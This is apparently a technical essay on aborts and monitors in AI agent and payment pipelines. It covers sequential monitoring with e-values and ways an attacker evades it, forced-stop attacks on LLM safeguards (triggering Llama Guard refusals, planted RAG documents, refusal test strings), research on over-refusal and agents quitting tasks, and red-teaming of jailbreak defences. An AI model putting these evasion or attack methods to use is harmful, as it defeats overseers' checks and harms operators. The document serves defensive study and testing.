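*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), which concerns recovery in language-model agents, describes an older technique called a saga. A saga divides a long transaction into small ones that each commit separately, and pairs each with a compensating operation that can undo its effects. For example, if a company reserves a budget, orders chairs and pays a deposit, but then can't arrange delivery, it reclaims the deposit, cancels the order and releases the budget. A saga is useful here because the company can't keep its records locked for the three weeks between ordering the chairs and receiving them.

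*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) states that a system can return to an earlier checkpoint only if every operation since then that changed something outside the system has an inverse. Many business actions have only an approximate inverse. A supplier may charge for a cancellation, and a fraudster won't return a deposit. The compensating operations can also fail. If each of four works 98% of the time, independently of the others, all four work only about 92% of the time. Irreversible steps should therefore come as late as possible, after every check that could stop the process.

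*SagaLLM* (2025) adapts sagas to groups of language-model agents. It saves the inputs, outputs and reasoning of each operation, so that it can reverse one operation or use a record of dependencies to reverse a whole workflow. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the inputs for the compensating operations, because the model may invent them. If it invented the account for a refund, sending the money there would add a new loss. Reversal is also harder when several agents work at once, because undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

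### Deciding when warnings add up

Several weak warnings together may justify an abort even when one alone would not. But repeating a simple test at every step stops too many sound processes. If the test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the steps are independent, a sound process of 20 steps has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that accumulates evidence instead. It keeps a running score *M*, which starts at 1. After each step, it multiplies *M* by the probability of the latest observation in a harmful process, divided by its probability in a sound one. Suppose a check warns on 40% of steps in a harmful process and 10% in a sound one, independently at each step. A warning multiplies *M* by 0.4/0.1, or 4, and a step without a warning multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds.

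| Step | Warning | Multiplier | *M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Yes | 4 | 2.67 |
| 3 | No | 0.67 | 1.78 |
| 4 | Yes | 4 | 7.11 |
| 5 | Yes | 4 | 28.44 |

Let *α* now be the acceptable rate of false stops and *β* the acceptable rate of missed stops. Wald's test stops the process when *M* reaches about (1 − *β*)/*α* and accepts it as sound when *M* falls to about *β*/(1 − *α*). With *α* = 5% and *β* = 10%, these thresholds are 18 and 0.105. The test stops the process in the table at step 5. Six steps without a warning would instead have lowered *M* to 0.088, and the test would have ended by accepting the process as sound.

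A monitor can also keep checking for as long as the process runs, using e-values. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) defines these as non-negative numbers that average at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. Here the hypothesis is that the process is sound. *M* is an e-value because its average multiplier in a sound process is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.67, or 1.

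Under Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that *M* ever reaches 1/*α* in a sound process is at most *α*. For a 5% limit the threshold is 20, which the process in the table also crosses at step 5. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) gives a short proof. In a sound process, the expected value of *M* after the next step is never higher than its current value, so *M* averages at most 1 whenever the monitor stops. If *M* reached 20 in more than 5% of cases, those cases alone would push the average above 1.

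The guarantee fails if the monitor counts the same evidence several times. If five checks read the same misleading sentence and each returns a warning score of 4, multiplying the scores gives 1,024. Their average, 4, remains valid however strongly the checks depend on one another. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) uses e-values to judge the decisions of deployed agents partly because they can be averaged in this way, and partly because operators may stop an agent at any time, which invalidates many classical tests.

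A score of 20 or more does not necessarily justify an abort. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a score of 28.44 raises the probability of fraud to about 2.8%. That probability justifies aborting the $8,000 payment while the bank still holds the batch, but not after the money has moved.

### Attacks that stay below the threshold

Ville's inequality limits false stops, but it doesn't limit how long the monitor takes to catch an attacker. An attacker who triggers warnings on 15% of steps, compared with 10% in a sound process, has at least an 80% chance of never reaching a score of 20, however long the process runs.

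An attacker can also behave well at first. After 20 steps without a warning, *M* is about 0.0003, and it then takes nine consecutive warnings to raise *M* to 20, compared with three at the start. Wald's test would already have accepted the process as sound, ending the monitoring.

A monitor can guard against this by averaging several tests that start at different times. For a process of 40 steps, it could start one test at each step and give them equal weight, counting each test as 1 until it starts. After 20 quiet steps, four consecutive warnings would be enough to stop the process. If the attack began at the first step, stopping it would take five warnings, instead of the three needed with a single test started at that step. The average is still an e-value at every step, so the 5% limit on false stops holds.

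Harm can add up even when no single step looks suspicious. If a company reviews only payments of $500 or more, a fraudster can send 100 invoices for $490 and collect $49,000. Slow drift defeated ConfGuard's history test in a similar way. A limit on the combined total paid to all new accounts, say $5,000 a month, would cap the loss if the pipeline checked it before every payment. With a separate limit for each account, the fraudster could divide the invoices among several accounts.

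Other attacks exploit the commit point. A fraudster can submit an invoice just before the batch leaves, so that the real supplier's complaint arrives too late. Someone with access to the payment file can wait until the checks have finished and then change the bank account. The pipeline should compare the final payment with the approved one immediately before the commit point. Holding payments to new accounts for a day also leaves more time to stop them before that point, although honest suppliers have to wait.

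### Sequential tests for language-model agents

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of test to agents that solve mathematical problems and answer questions. A second model, the verifier, scores the agent's work after each step. Using past runs with known outcomes, the method estimates how much more likely the scores so far are in a failing run than in a successful one. It stops the agent when this ratio, which plays the role of *M*, gets too high.

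Because the ratio is only an estimate, the threshold of 1/*α* no longer guarantees the limit on false stops. The researchers instead set the threshold using the highest ratio reached in each of a set of successful runs. With their settings, a 5% limit requires at least 116 successful runs. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and the monitor never stops anything. ConfGuard has the same problem when it has too few machine histories.

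The table shows the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with a limit of 40% on false stops.

| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw scores | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a calibrated threshold | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's scores with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

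Of the methods that stayed within the limit, the estimated ratio with a calibrated threshold caught the most failing runs, but it also stopped 31% of sound runs, which few companies could accept. When the aim was to save computing on a set of mathematics problems, the method used 84% of the original tokens (the units of text that a model processes), but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. The other verifier-based methods needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy.

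These experiments concerned ordinary failures. An attacker who makes harmful runs resemble successful ones could greatly reduce the share of harmful runs the monitor catches, without raising the rate of false stops on clean runs.

### Giving agents an option to quit

An agent can also stop itself. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language models as agents on 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The instructions were harmless but left out important details. In one example, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contains two.

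The researchers compared agents told nothing about quitting, agents told that they could quit, and agents told to quit if they could not rule out harm or needed more information. Another language model rated the agents' safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Telling agents they could quit raised safety by 0.17 on average. Telling them when to quit raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03, but the effect varied widely.

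| Model | Safety without the option | Safety when told when to quit | Change in helpfulness | Tasks the agent quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | +0.03 | 0% |

The small average loss of helpfulness offers limited reassurance because most agents scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness to begin with, so their scores could not fall much. The tasks were also designed to contain risks, so the results do not show how often the agents would quit ordinary work without such risks. No one tried to persuade the agents to continue.

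*NAQD Env* (2026), a benchmark for withdrawing selectively from a task, tested three small models and found no consistent practical benefit from adding instructions to quit. For each model in a given test setting, the share of runs with an unsafe attempt differed by at most eight percentage points between prompts. One model made fewer unsafe attempts than the others but was also the worst at continuing when it should have. The lack of a consistent benefit fits Bonagiri and colleagues' finding that the small Llama model ignored the option to quit, and suggests that such instructions are not a dependable safeguard across models. Ordinary code outside the model can enforce a spending limit whether or not the agent chooses to quit.

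### Knight Capital's missing stop

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it couldn't quickly stop its own software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still had an old function that divided large orders into small ones. The function had once counted completed trades and stopped when an order was full, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether the function still worked. When new orders activated the function, it sent trades without stopping.

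The server and the rest of the system turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so limits on the size of individual orders would not have caught the problem. They left Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. Knight's final loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading.

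Knight had relevant warnings and limits, but they couldn't trigger an abort. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any automatic control. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in about a second. Senior staff noticed the positions on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits and couldn't block orders.

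While the system was still trading, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. This made the problem worse by activating the old function on those servers too. A tested procedure for disconnecting the system from the market would have been safer than diagnosing it while it ran.

The SEC's market-access rule, Rule 15c3-5, already required brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that exceed price or size limits, individually or over a short period, and orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). Nobody attacked Knight, but an attacker could cause the same kind of harm by keeping each order small.

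### Circuit breakers and the rush to sell

Stock markets use circuit breakers to stop trading when prices fall sharply. The pause is meant to give investors time to gather information, but investors who expect it may sell sooner because they won't be able to sell during the pause. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China introduced circuit breakers in January 2016. A 5% move in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the day. According to Jian, Zhu and colleagues in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, the index reached the 5% limit at 1:12 pm on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and the 7% limit at 1:33 pm, six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached them at 9:42 and 9:58 am, with about a minute of trading in between. The authorities suspended the rule the next day.

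The Chinese regulator denied that the circuit breaker was the main cause of the fall. But the regulator's spokesman said the breaker's negative effects had outweighed the positive ones, according to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016). Analysts and investors thought the breaker's two limits were too low and too close together.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model of a market to explain how an approaching halt can speed up selling. During a halt, investors can't sell in response to bad news, so holding shares becomes riskier. Some sell early, which lowers the price and brings the halt closer. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, reports that the researchers found a similar pattern in US futures from 2013 to 2020, with volatility and trading increasing as the market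 approached its limit. Bad news could cause some of this by moving prices towards the limit and making investors nervous.

The Chinese evidence supports a narrower version of the magnet effect. Jian and colleagues found that sudden price jumps became more likely as the index approached a limit, but volatility and the chance of a further fall changed little. In a comparison period without circuit breakers, distance from the same limits had no significant effect on jumps, which makes bad news alone a less likely explanation. But the rule lasted only four trading days, and some earlier studies of other markets found no magnet effect. Kim, Suardi and Zhao conclude in *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment.

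The width of the limits probably matters. US trading pauses after a fall of 7%, pauses again at 13% and stops for the day at 20%. Vereckey reports that Chen advises setting wider limits in markets that normally vary more, and looking for direct signs of disorder instead of relying only on price. In a payment pipeline, a fraudster who learns that an account is under review has a similar reason to hurry and may withdraw the money before the company can recall it. The pipeline should therefore avoid revealing how close it is to an abort.

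### EU rules on stopping

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. As appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but the article does not require such plans in every case. It also requires resilience against outsiders who try to change a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses.

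These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The listed uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and eligibility for public benefits, but not paying a company's invoices.

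## Attacks that force a pipeline to stop

The EU rules give the people who oversee a system a stop button, but an attacker who can reach the button can use it too. An attacker can force stops in four ways: by writing an input that triggers a check, by forging the stop signal, by sending reviewers more cases than they can handle, or by causing so many false stops that the operators switch the mechanism off. Each method needs its own defence. For example, signing the stop signal exposes forgeries but does not prevent a harmless document from triggering a genuine check.

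### Inputs that trigger a check

In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* reports that a car stayed in place until someone removed the cone, and that the group, Safe Street Rebel, had done this dozens of times in a few months. Mission Local (2023) followed its members as they targeted three cars on the night of 8 July. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the group opposed the expansion of the Waymo and Cruise taxi services.

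Neither company told reporters why a cone disables its cars. Ziwen Wan, who studied open-source driving software, said such software can be extremely conservative because a safety violation would be very serious. Stopping is a sensible response to an unknown object on the hood, but a car stopped in a traffic lane is not safe for everyone else. Over six months, the city's police and fire departments counted 55 incidents in which driverless cars got in the way of rescue operations, sometimes by blocking firehouse driveways.

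The same kind of attack works on the safeguards of language models. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, added a short text to harmless requests to make a safeguard reject them. They assume the attacker can alter the template that the victim's software wraps around every request, for example by exploiting a software flaw. The table shows how many harmless requests the safeguards then blocked. Llama Guard is a family of models that classify requests as safe or unsafe.

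| Safeguard | What the attacker can see | Blocked, text at the end | Blocked, text at a random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | The whole model | 96.3% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | The whole model | 97.2% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | The whole model | 98.8% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Only its answers | 85.1% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Only its answers | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | Only its answers | 15.5% | 12.0% |

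Zhang and colleagues found that about 30 characters were enough to block over 97% of requests on Llama Guard 3, even when they allowed only English words. Each new version of Llama Guard was easier to trigger than the last, which they take as a sign that its developers paid little attention to false stops under attack. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o was harder to trigger because it reasons about a request, but they did not test this.

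An attacker who can supply training data can cause refusals without access to the victim's requests. After training on 10 examples of harmless requests followed by refusals, GPT-3.5 refused 57.4% of harmless requests. After training on 20 examples that tied the refusals to an ordinary-looking phrase, it refused 77.8% of requests containing that phrase. GPT-4o was again less affected, with refusal rates of 2.3% and 12.5%, respectively.

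The researchers also tried two existing defences against inputs that get past safeguards. Both made the forced stops less frequent, but they also made the safeguard much less accurate. Even without an attack, it caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and blocked more than 10% of safe ones.

All these models are old by now, but *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that safety training still has the side effect of making models reject harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes this to harmless phrases within the harmful requests in the training data, which the model learns to associate with refusal. If so, an attacker may be able to provoke a refusal with words that no filter would block.

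Anyone who can edit a victim's template could also break the victim's software, but refusals have the advantage of looking like ordinary caution. Planting a document requires less access and is just as hard to notice. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) describes attacks on systems in which a language model answers questions using retrieved documents. A single planted document could make the system refuse to answer a chosen question, supposedly because it lacked information or because an answer would be unsafe.

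The system retrieved the planted document for its target question more than 97% of the time and never for unrelated questions. In the standard setting, the model also received four other documents, which could contain the information it needed. The paper suggests that a business might use such an attack to keep bad reviews out of automated summaries. Unlike a wrong answer, "I don't know" gives readers no claim to check against the facts. Models that scored higher on existing safety tests were also more vulnerable, probably because they decline to answer more readily.

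The attacker has to know the exact question and may have to try up to about 32,000 versions of a document, with one query for each, to find one that works. The question is easy to learn if a company asks the same one about every invoice.

An attacker can force some stops without searching for an input that triggers them. In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, Olejnik explains that a provider's documented test string for refusals can halt an agent pipeline if it appears in a document the model reads. The stop can look like a normal completion, so an automated audit may end before it has checked anything. Olejnik advises developers to filter out such strings and record the item as "assessment incomplete".

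### What a forced stop costs

*ConfGuard* estimates the cost of the forced-stop attack mentioned earlier, which altered sensor readings so that the maintenance monitor escalated 96.1% of queries, without causing any wrong orders. The researchers assume that each escalation takes a planner half an hour and costs $45. Escalations therefore cost about $43 per decision under attack, compared with about $1.20 without an attack, when the monitor escalated 2.7% of readings from the same engines. For every 100 decisions, the planners' work would rise from about 80 minutes to 48 hours.

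By these figures, a forced stop is much less harmful than a wrong order. When only a defensive prompt protected the agent, an attack combining false text with altered sensor readings cost $587 per decision. But the $43 covers only the planners' time and assumes that someone is free to do the work. If the extra load delays one necessary repair until the machine breaks down, the researchers' $50,000 estimate for a missed failure equals the cost of about 1,100 escalations.

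### Forged stop signals

Polish trains apply their emergency brakes when they receive a radio signal called radio-stop. Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland’s train system* (2023) explains that the signal was neither encrypted nor authenticated, so a train would brake for a forged signal as it would for a real one.

On the night of 25 August 2023, unauthorised signals delayed more than 20 rail services in north-west Poland. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reported that nearly 100 trains were stopped or delayed in at least four regions over the weekend. Police arrested two men on the Sunday, one of them a serving police officer. Two days later, forged signals stopped another 25 trains in four regions, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023).

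The motive remained in dispute. Someone had also played the Russian anthem over railway radios, and a deputy interior minister saw the incidents as an attempt to destabilise Poland before an election. A Polish cybersecurity site called them pranks because sending the signal required no hacking.

Whether a forged stop signal endangers passengers depends on where the train stops. The railway operator said the forged signals had affected only timetables and had not endangered passengers. However, ABW's *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*, a notice from Poland's internal security agency, describes a man who for more than a year stopped trains on bridges in Wrocław and so risked a major accident. Those incidents began in March 2024, months after the first arrests had drawn national attention to the weakness.

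The system was open because anyone with a railway radio should be able to stop a train at once in an emergency. A missed stop could kill people, while a false one usually causes a delay of a few minutes. That comparison holds when false stops are accidental, but they do more harm once someone can cause them at will.

### When escalations outrun the reviewers

Suppose a pipeline makes 10,000 decisions a day and escalates 2% of them when nobody attacks. That gives 200 reviews, and the reviewers can handle 400. Suppose also that the pipeline escalates 41.3% of hostile requests, the share that Jev sent to reviewers under attack at a threshold of 0.8. If *h* is the hostile share of traffic, the daily number of escalations is

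10,000 × [0.02(1 − *h*) + 0.413*h*] = 200 + 3,930*h*.

This reaches 400 when *h* is 200/3,930, or about 5.1%. Beyond that point, the queue grows every day that the attack continues.

| Hostile share | Honest cases escalated | Hostile cases escalated | Total | Compared with capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 spare |
| 2% | 196 | 83 | 279 | 121 spare |
| 5.1% | 190 | 210 | 400 | Full |
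| 10% | 180 | 413 | 593 | 193 too many |
| 20% | 160 | 826 | 986 | 586 too many |

At a hostile share of 10%, the backlog after five days is 965 cases, or about two and a half days of work. If an attack aimed at escalation succeeded 96.1% of the time, as in the maintenance test, the queue would overflow at a hostile share of about 2.1%, or 213 decisions a day.

Delays begin before the queue overflows because cases don't arrive evenly. The simplest queueing model treats the reviewers as one fast reviewer and assumes random arrivals. Under this model, a case takes 1/(capacity − arrivals) working days on average. With an eight-hour day, that is 2.4 minutes at 200 escalations a day and 48 minutes at 390, when the hostile share is still only 4.8%.

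Doubling the number of reviewers would raise the limit from 5.1% to about 15%. If a review costs $10, the extra capacity costs $4,000 a day when the reviewers have no other work. Halving the clean escalation rate to 1% would raise the limit to 7.4% without hiring anyone, but a company that does this by lowering its confidence threshold will also carry out more wrong decisions.

Once the queue is full, the company must either let cases wait or release some without review. If cases wait, the attacker has forced the pipeline to stop. If some are released, whatever the reviewers would have caught in them gets through. An attacker can therefore flood the queue first and send the real fraud afterwards. Reviewing the largest payments first limits the damage, but an attacker may respond by flooding the queue with large invoices.

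### The Waymo stoppages

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco overloaded Waymo's process for reviewing requests from its cars, with no attacker involved. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in requests created a backlog, and the slow responses added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that cars froze in the middle of rides. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area and directed its cars to pull over and park.

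Waymo says that the same procedure had worked in smaller outages. Reviewers can keep up when one car in a hundred needs review at any moment, but a power cut makes many cars need it at once. The queue calculation above spreads cases over the day, so it would not have revealed this danger.

Some of the stopped robotaxis also blocked others, according to Stanford CIS, so clearing a street could mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car as a separate case. The outage had also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a connection cannot get an answer however many staff are available. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineer Philip Koopman argues that regulators should now demand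 proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake.

An attacker can overload the machines in a pipeline too. *AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied pipelines in which one model finds objects in an image and passes each to another model, such as a licence-plate reader. The attack altered images so that the first model detected many objects that weren't there, and the later models had to process every one. In a traffic-monitoring pipeline, one image could take 13.6 seconds instead of 45 milliseconds. Slowdowns of this size require full access to the models, and the largest with less access was 17-fold.

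A confidence threshold didn't help, because the false objects had high confidence. Limiting the queues between the models restored the speed, but only because the pipeline discarded 96.7% of its detections without reporting the loss. An operator who watched only the speed would have thought the defence was working.

### False stops that discredit a check

An attacker may want to get rid of a check altogether. *ConfGuard* reports, without giving figures, that operators switch off machine monitoring because of nuisance alarms. Clerks who routinely unlock mismatched invoices have in effect switched off the invoice check.

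An attacker can make removing a check look like a sound business decision. Suppose a check escalates 20 invoices a day, two of which are bad. At the usual costs, including a $500 loss for each wrong payment, escalation is worthwhile if more than 2.4% of these invoices are bad, so at 10% the check easily pays for itself. If an attacker then sends 64 more good invoices a day that trigger the check, only two of 84 are bad, or just under 2.4%, and the company would save a little money by paying them all without escalation.

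Once the company removes the check, the attacker can send as many of the fraudulent invoices it used to catch as he likes, so fraud may rise above two invoices a day. The company should therefore calculate the check's value separately for the suppliers behind the sudden increase before it changes anything for the rest.

After the power cut, Waymo began giving its cars more information about outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This may well be an improvement, since the outage was real. But an attacker who wanted the cars to ask for confirmation less often would try to put the same pressure on Waymo.

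### Authenticated stop signals

The receiver of an authenticated stop signal checks its cryptographic code before obeying. The code must change each time, or an attacker could record a genuine signal and replay it. Authentication is the most direct defence against forgery, but adoption can be slow, as it was in Poland.

In Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi*, the head of the railway operator estimated that switching from analogue to digital radios would cost about 200 million złoty. The companies that run the trains would pay most of it. In January 2025, Poland's infrastructure ministry told parliament that the digital system covered about 1,600 kilometres of line (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). The current project was to cover about 13,800 kilometres, but the operator and its contractor were in mediation over the schedule,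 and the ministry could not give a completion date.

The ministry said the railway can't switch off the analogue system entirely until the digital one is running. Trains that still accept the old signal remain open to forged alarms, but a train that ignored unauthenticated alarms could miss a real one from an older radio. With authentication, a genuine alarm can also fail because a key is lost or has expired. Authentication doesn't protect against insiders with a valid radio, or against someone putting a cone on a self-driving car's hood, which makes the car's own software stop it.

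### Limits per source

A company can cap how many escalations one supplier may cause in a day. In the queue example, reviewers have room for 200 more cases, so with a limit of five per supplier, an attacker needs at least 40 supplier accounts to fill the queue. How much this helps depends on how hard it is to open an account. Limits on queries would also slow the search for a document that blocks answers, but the finished attack needs only one document.

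The pipeline still has to handle the sixth case. If it pays the invoice, an attacker can use up the limit and then send a fraudulent invoice. If it holds the invoice without review, a rival can block the chair supplier's real invoices by submitting false ones in its name. The limit should therefore apply to the verified sender, not the name printed on the invoice.

*ConfGuard* proposes limiting the number of escalations from each machine but does not test such a limit. A machine that is about to fail may produce many justified escalations, and a simple limit would cut them off when the machine most needs attention. Combining repeated escalations from one machine into a single case would save the planners' time without hiding the warning.

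### Confirmation by an independent channel

After forged stop signals became more common, Polish dispatchers and drivers began to confirm by voice whether a signal had come from their area. If it hadn't, the trains moved on within a few minutes, according to Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń radio stop zajmie polskim liniom kolejowym jeszcze rok*. This was useful because it needed no new equipment, and the train companies still had 42% of their devices to replace at the time. The confirmation doesn't delay a genuine emergency stop because the train brakes before the staff check the signal.

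The second channel has to be out of the attacker's reach. People who can play an anthem over railway radios may also be able to imitate a dispatcher, so staff would be safer confirming by telephone. Similarly, requiring two automated checks to agree, as in *k*-of-*n* voting, helps only if one input can't trigger both.

The channel also needs enough capacity. Waymo's confirmation requests were a safeguard of this kind, and they became the bottleneck. Staff who have dismissed 50 forged alarms may dismiss the next one too quickly.

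### A charge for false alarms

Charging for false alarms makes it expensive to raise many of them. A company could ask for a deposit from anyone who objects to a payment, and return it if the objection is justified. A $10 deposit would cover the cost of a review, but it would not deter a rival who stands to gain $5,000 from the delay.

A larger deposit deters honest people first. Suppose an objection costs $50 if it is wrong. A warehouse worker who thinks there is a 10% chance that an invoice is false would lose $45 on average by objecting, but the company would want to review any $500 case with a chance above 2.4%. The charge works better for large organisations, which raise many alarms and can absorb a few mistakes, than for individuals who may raise one a year.

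The company also has to know whom to charge. If a planted document causes the stop, it may bill the victim who opened the document. Criminal penalties also depend on identifying the attacker. The two men arrested in 2023 faced up to eight years in prison, yet the man in Wrocław kept stopping trains until officers caught him in the act.

### Restricted operation instead of a full halt

An attack meant to force a stop does less harm if the pipeline can keep running in a limited way. Waymo's cars crossed thousands of intersections with dark traffic lights by treating each one as a four-way stop. A company with an overflowing queue could keep paying invoices of up to $200 to accounts it has paid before, and hold the rest.

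An attacker may then force the restricted mode to exploit it. If the pipeline skips its usual review of invoices below $200 in this mode, a fraudster with access to an approved account can flood the queue and then send many small invoices. As with payments to new accounts, a limit on the combined total would cap the loss, and the company should test the restricted mode as carefully as normal operation. The camera pipelines that discarded most of their detections were also running in a restricted mode, but nobody had decided which detections they could safely discard.

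A stop should also cover no more than it has to. Olejnik recommends isolating the items in a batch so that a refusal on one document can't suppress the others. If the payment program holds the whole batch because of one suspicious invoice, the attacker has delayed every supplier's payment instead of just one. A narrow stop is riskier when the threat affects the whole batch, for example if someone has tampered with the payment file.

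### Alarms on an abnormal stop rate

Forced stops are visible, so *ConfGuard* suggests detecting them by monitoring the escalation rate across the whole fleet. Its calibration limits escalations on clean machines, so a rate far above the normal range is evidence of an attack. The researchers have not yet built or tested such an alarm.

In the queue example, clean traffic produces an average of 200 escalations a day. If the cases are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 14. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average would go off at 242 escalations, which an attacker reaches with a hostile share of about 1.1%. The company would learn of the attack long before the queue overflowed at a hostile share of 5.1%. False alarms would occur about once in two years.

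Real invoices are less regular. A late delivery record can block many of them at once, and more invoices than usual arrive at the end of the month. If the standard deviation is 60 instead of 14, the alarm goes off only at 380, shortly before the queue is full. If the company keeps recalculating the average from recent days, an attacker can also raise it by slowly increasing the number of forced stops.

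The alarm detects a change but not its cause. A power cut and an attack can produce the same rise, so lowering the thresholds automatically in response would give an attacker a way to weaken them. A person should look at which checks and suppliers account for the increase.

A total can also hide an attack on a single victim. If a rival gets all five of the chair supplier's daily invoices held, the company's total number of held invoices rises from about 200 to 205, well within the normal range. The supplier's hold rate rises from 2% to 100%, so the company also needs to track the rate for each supplier.

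## How to test vetoes and aborts against adversaries

Some of these defences, such as *ConfGuard*'s alarm on the escalation rate, are still untested proposals. A company that wants to rely on one needs a red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, to find out how the defence behaves when someone tries to defeat it. Replaying last year's invoices or a list of known attacks won't show that.

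### Naming the harm and testing both aims

The red team starts by writing down the harm the veto or abort should prevent, such as money going to an account that doesn't belong to the supplier. This defines what counts as a missed stop. If the team instead writes "the model flags fraudulent invoices", a flag counts as a success even when the payment has already gone out.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a safeguard that Anthropic built against requests for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. They reasoned that, to cause harm, a non-expert would need reliable, detailed answers to most of the questions that come up along the way, so they mainly measured whether one method of attack worked across a whole set of questions. They call a method that does this a universal jailbreak.

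Some of the team's testers then try to get false invoices paid, while others try to get sound invoices stopped. The two goals need separate searches, because an edit that lowers a model's confidence may not change its answer. Published evaluations concentrate on the first goal, so a company worried about forced stops will usually have to measure them itself.

### What the red team knows and attacks

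A red team testing a pipeline with a confidence gate should know the thresholds, see the scores and know how the pipeline combines its checks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) show how much such knowledge helps an attacker. They tested detectors of altered images against attackers who didn't know about the detector, knew its design, or knew everything about it. One detector caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits from an attacker unaware of it. An attacker with full knowledge succeeded every time, with changes to the images only about 10% larger than without the detector.

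It makes sense to run the uninformed attack first because it takes little effort, and if the mechanism fails, no further testing is needed. Passing proves little. Keeping a mechanism secret also protects it less than designers hope. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested a defence for software agents that depends on a hidden second run of the model. An automated search beat it in 76% of cases without information about how it worked, and in 95% with that information.

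Tests should target the whole pipeline. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, the classifier flagged one participant's harmful answers, but a fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens, roughly 100 words, reach the user after the flag. As a result, the participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. A test of the classifier alone would have recorded a correct stop. Testing one component alone can also overstate the risk, since an invoice that fools the scoring model does no harm if the comparison with the warehouse receipt then blocks it.

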